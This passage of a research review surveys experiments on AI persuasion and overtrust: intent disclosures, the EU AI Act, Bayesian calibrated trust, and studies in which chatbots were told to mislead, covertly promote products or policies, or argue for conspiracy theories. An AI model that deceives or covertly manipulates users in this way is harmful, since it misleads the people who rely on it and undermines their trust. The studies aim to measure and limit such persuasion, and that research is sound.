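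The two parts of credibility, trustworthiness and expertise, may explain this result. On this reading, people learned nothing new from the label, so they had no reason to change any allowance they already made for an AI. The intent disclosure revealed a hidden aim, which gave them a reason to doubt the chatbot's trustworthiness but little reason to doubt its expertise.

This is one interpretation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer another. They draw on the persuasion knowledge model, in which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them examine it more critically. In support, people who saw the disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of awareness that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The two explanations overlap, since a hidden aim is a reason both to distrust a source and to argue back. The data can't separate the explanations, because Rauchfleisch and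 Jungherr did not ask how expert or trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the disclosure revealed its aim, method and secrecy together.

An experiment with a different kind of warning favours the trustworthiness reading. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which argued for the view of most economists. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. It had this effect without revealing any instruction to persuade, although a claim about skewed data could also make people doubt what ChatGPT knows. People who saw the warning wrote and argued more,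 so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

General warnings can work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect by 48%. But two other experiments found no clear benefit from disclosure. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book while talking to a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without any notice, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when they were warned beforehand and each promoted book was labelled "Sponsored", a difference that was not statistically significant.

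The amount of detail may explain part of this disagreement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide them, whereas a "Sponsored" label shows only that someone has paid. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants never connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. But detail can't explain all of it, because in one of the AI literacy experiments a general warning reduced persuasion about as much as a specific one. The topics, chatbots and decisions also differed, and no experiment has yet varied these separately.

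Disclosing intent also doesn't show people whether a claim is true. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the claims in the conversations Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied as accurate, so the disclosure mostly made people more resistant to accurate, if one-sided, information. A public health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might lose persuasive power in the same way. In the study, the disclosure also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it.

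### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow this rule and used the European Commission's badge. Their participants were British, but the result suggests that the required notice will do little to limit persuasion by a chatbot that people already recognise as an AI.

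A rule requiring AI disclosure may have more effect where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a human. If Ballot and colleagues are right that people are more persuaded on health topics by a source they believe is human, disclosure would remove that advantage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their conclusion to direct conversations, since people scrolling through a social media feed may not know what produced a post. People may also have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, even if knowing doesn't change their opinions.

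Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest protecting people against persuasion by adding a disclosure of intent to the existing notice. Their model is Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, which requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data, to explain the logic of their targeting. The law does not cover AI chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on operators reporting their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Covert influence operations would presumably ignore the rule, and people may pay less attention to notices they see every day.

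### Persuasion after ten months

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from Hackenburg and colleagues' three policy experiments rated their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single conversation with an AI therefore seems to have a small but lasting effect. Repeated conversations might have a larger one, but the experiments did not test this.

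The sleeper effect depends on a discounting cue, which makes people doubt a message at first. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants no such cue, so there was no initial doubt that could fade, and the decline is not evidence against the effect. Their follow-up measured how long ordinary persuasion lasts.

No published experiment appears to have tested the sleeper effect with an AI source. Disclosure of intent would be a natural cue, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who tested such a disclosure, measured opinions only once after the conversation. They also showed it before and during the chat, whereas the sleeper effect is more likely when the cue comes afterwards. Their disclosure left half of the persuasion in place, but Gruder and colleagues argued that the cue must cancel persuasion completely at first.

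Salvi and colleagues revealed the chatbot's aim after participants had chosen a book and decided whether to keep it or take a dollar. Given the chance to reconsider, most of those who had kept their book still did, and the share keeping it fell by only about 5 percentage points. Because the disclosure undid so little of the persuasion, there was little to recover later, and Salvi and colleagues did not ask participants again after a delay.

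The closest evidence on memory comes from *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), in which participants produced ideas and texts alone and with an AI chatbot, and later had to identify the source of each. They were less accurate for work that had involved the AI, especially when it had helped with only the ideas or only the writing, and they were often confident when wrong. People may therefore forget that an AI was the source of something they now believe. But participants were recalling their own creative work, and the experiment did not measure persuasion.

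## The case that people trust AI advice too readily

The third view is that people trust AI too much. AI systems answer fluently, at length and with apparent confidence, and people may trust them more than their accuracy justifies. Labeling an answer as AI-generated would do little to prevent this, because the reader already thinks too highly of AI.

### Algorithm appreciation and the machine heuristic

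In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and free of human bias. The evidence that people use this shortcut is mixed. People have rated AI journalists as less biased than human ones, but a chatbot as less objective than a scientist.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. People moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion can both occur if people start out trusting algorithms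 and lose confidence once they see errors.

Experiments of this kind usually measure reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 160 has moved 60% of the way to the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.6. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The weight alone doesn't show whether someone relied on advice too much, because the right weight depends on how good the adviser is.

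### What calibrated trust would be

Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how often the source is right. For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives an exact standard. Let p be the probability that a person gives to the advised answer before hearing the advice, and r the probability that the adviser is right. If the advised answer is correct, the adviser recommends it with probability r. If it is wrong, the adviser recommends it with probability 1 − r. The person's belief in the advised answer should then be:

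belief after advice = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

For someone with no idea of the answer, p is 0.5, and their belief in the adviser's answer should equal the adviser's accuracy, whether that is 0.9, 0.5 or 0. An adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the person knows this and picks the other answer. The formula also implies that when people disagree with an adviser, they should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer.

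People rarely know how accurate an adviser is, so they have to estimate it from experience. Suppose they start by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely and then see four answers. If all four are correct, they should put the probability that the next answer is right at 5/6, or about 0.83. If all four are wrong, they should put it at 1/6, or about 0.17.

This calculation includes only the adviser's verdict, but a good explanation is also evidence. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) set out a Bayesian account in which an argument's quality and its source's reliability multiply each other's effect, and their experiments supported it. A person may therefore have good reason to accept a sound proof from an adviser with a bad record.

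### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that come close to testing people against this standard. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard, and students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of them by text with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which students had been unsure about, it always argued against their first answer.

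On that last question, 95% of students switched to the AI's answer if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students had been about 60% sure of their own answers, so by the Bayesian rule they should have switched only in the first case. Good explanations might have justified some of the other switches. But students switched no more often when the AI's answer was true (76%) than when it was false (82%), so its explanations were not helping them find the truth.

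The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The AI's record now made no difference, and it persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them.

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. To make students harder to persuade on the last question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI always argued for the false answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many students switched to the false answer on the last question.

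| Advice | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, the AI's record strongly affected how often they followed it. Without feedback, they followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback had a similar effect on hints, so students may have learned only whether the source was useful, without forming any closer relationship with it.

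The 67% figure looks worse than it is, because these students had good reason to defer to the AI. They had been about 97% sure of a correct answer, and if that confidence had been reliable, four good answers from the AI wouldn't have justified giving it up. But across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and the feedback had just shown these students that two of their four confident answers were mistaken while the AI had all four right. The AI still misled them, and a source with a good record can mislead well-calibrated people too.

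### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared AI with people. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online and had some of them act as advisers. The AI adviser was now GPT-5, and the human advisers got the same instructions as it did. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

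A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, participants sided 90% of the time with an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine's past performance to continue, and that human advisers may have explained even correct answers too badly to get credit for them.

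The AI's advantage probably came largely from its explanations, since its messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often. The results don't show that participants preferred machines as such. The instructions called every adviser "an advisor". Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised it, but those who had talked to a human guessed no better than chance. Believing that a human adviser was an AI made no clear difference to persuasion.

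*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that did isolate the effect of believing that a source is an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner described as either an AI or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and the replies persuaded them more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they considered fixed, so the extra persuasion came from weaker resistance and not necessarily from greater trust. This result conflicts with the earlier finding that an AI was more persuasive about COVID-19 conspiracy theories when it was labeled as human, but the participants in that study distrusted the vaccine and had much more reason to resist.

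Jones and colleagues also found that people may follow an AI's advice even when they rate its credibility low. Students in the first experiment rated the consistently wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them followed its advice on the last question.

### Why feedback matters

People usually ask an AI about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard for them to notice. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback may also come too late, as with advice about diet or investment, or may be hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the AI's advice on the application was to blame. People may never get a definite answer to historical or personal questions.

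People may be able to learn how much to trust an adviser without feedback, by noticing when advice sounds wrong. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people who estimated the dates of historical events could adapt to the quality of a human adviser without being shown the answers, perhaps because a wildly implausible date reveals an adviser's ignorance. Errors may be harder to notice in advice from an AI, which can give a convincing explanation for an implausible answer.

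The students in the second experiment did detect some falsehoods. On their first question, where they already felt confident, the AI persuaded them 88% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. They also estimated afterwards that the consistently wrong AI had made more mistakes than the consistently right one. But they didn't apply what they had noticed about the AI's reliability to the last question.

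People's confidence in their first answer was their main protection against false claims. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false answer than a true one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

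Even with feedback, students could not tell why the AI was wrong. Those who had faced the consistently wrong AI rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations for its false statements (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The AI had in fact been instructed to mislead. In terms of source credibility theory, students knew that the AI was not credible but not whether it lacked expertise or trustworthiness. The difference matters because an AI that knows little physics may still give good advice on cooking, while one with a hidden aim is least safe on the questions where that aim applies.

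Several features of the experiments limit their support for the third view. The first three used psychology students at one American university, and only these three tested people without feedback. Participants earned no money for correct answers. GPT-4.5 is an older model, and the experiments instructed both it and GPT-5 to persuade people. By contrast, ordinary assistants mostly make mistakes by accident, and are wrong much less than half the time. High initial trust may be appropriate for an assistant that usually gets such questions right. The stronger evidence of overtrust is that people did not rely on the advice less when it was bad.

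### Warmth and personal tailoring

If people trust a source because of its manner, a friendly assistant that knows its user should be especially persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this with 407 people, using a scenario in which a fictional city was considering a flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment recommending that the city set money aside for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that presented arguments against the experts, and decided again.

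Every participant received the same arguments, but the presentation varied. A warm assistant greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. A tailored one explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each reduced persuasion on their own, but an assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the neutral one. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow its advice, but neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion by changing trust.

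Most participants who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whatever its style. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people defer to an AI over experts. But the assistant always spoke last and brought new arguments, and no group heard those arguments from a person. The scenario also had no correct answer, so participants who changed their minds were not making a mistake.

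The result on warmth is hard to reconcile with Jones and colleagues' experiments, where an AI that flattered people in its first message was more likely to win them over. But that finding was a correlation, while Yazan and colleagues assigned the praise at random. The warm assistant in Yazan and colleagues' study also used fixed greetings and emojis, which may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood defences.

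### Advice on money and research

Experiments on more practical decisions support the third view more directly. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when people learned that a bank with an interest in their choice had provided it. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect.

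Professional experience may not prevent deference either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists chose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. They chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

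Since both methods were defensible, no single choice was an error, and following the agent could be a sensible way to save effort. But the combined effect of these choices is a problem, because in an exploratory analysis the agent's random preferences predicted 82% of the final recommendations. Yet only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Readers of such a recommendation would judge the specialist's credibility and have no reason to consider the AI's.

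### What this means for persuasion risk

A dishonest or faulty assistant can mislead people who trust it too readily, and being misled does not necessarily reduce their trust. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. Participants who spoke with the AI arguing for the conspiracy theory found the AI more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who spoke with the one arguing against it.

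The same experiments point to some defences. Later corrections reversed the harmful effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the AI much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But a correction requires someone to notice the falsehood, and the instruction and the refusals depend on whoever instructs or trains the model.

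AI companies have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

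The best evidence against alarm is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

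Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a long conversation about politics. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that participants in experiments give an AI their attention and trust it by default, while the public does neither. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.

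The field experiment makes it unlikely that a chatbot could quickly shift many people's views on a policy like this one by slipping arguments into everyday use. It is weaker evidence of how persuasive each covert argument was, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. People also already had a view on the policy. Jones and colleagues' students were often unsure of the answer and had an adviser to consult, which is closer to how people use an assistant for medical, legal or financial questions. People with such questions start the conversation themselves, so the assistant already has their attention, which Tadepalli's campaigns could not get.

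*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A user who doesn't know enough to check an assistant's reasons can't easily tell persuasion from manipulation.
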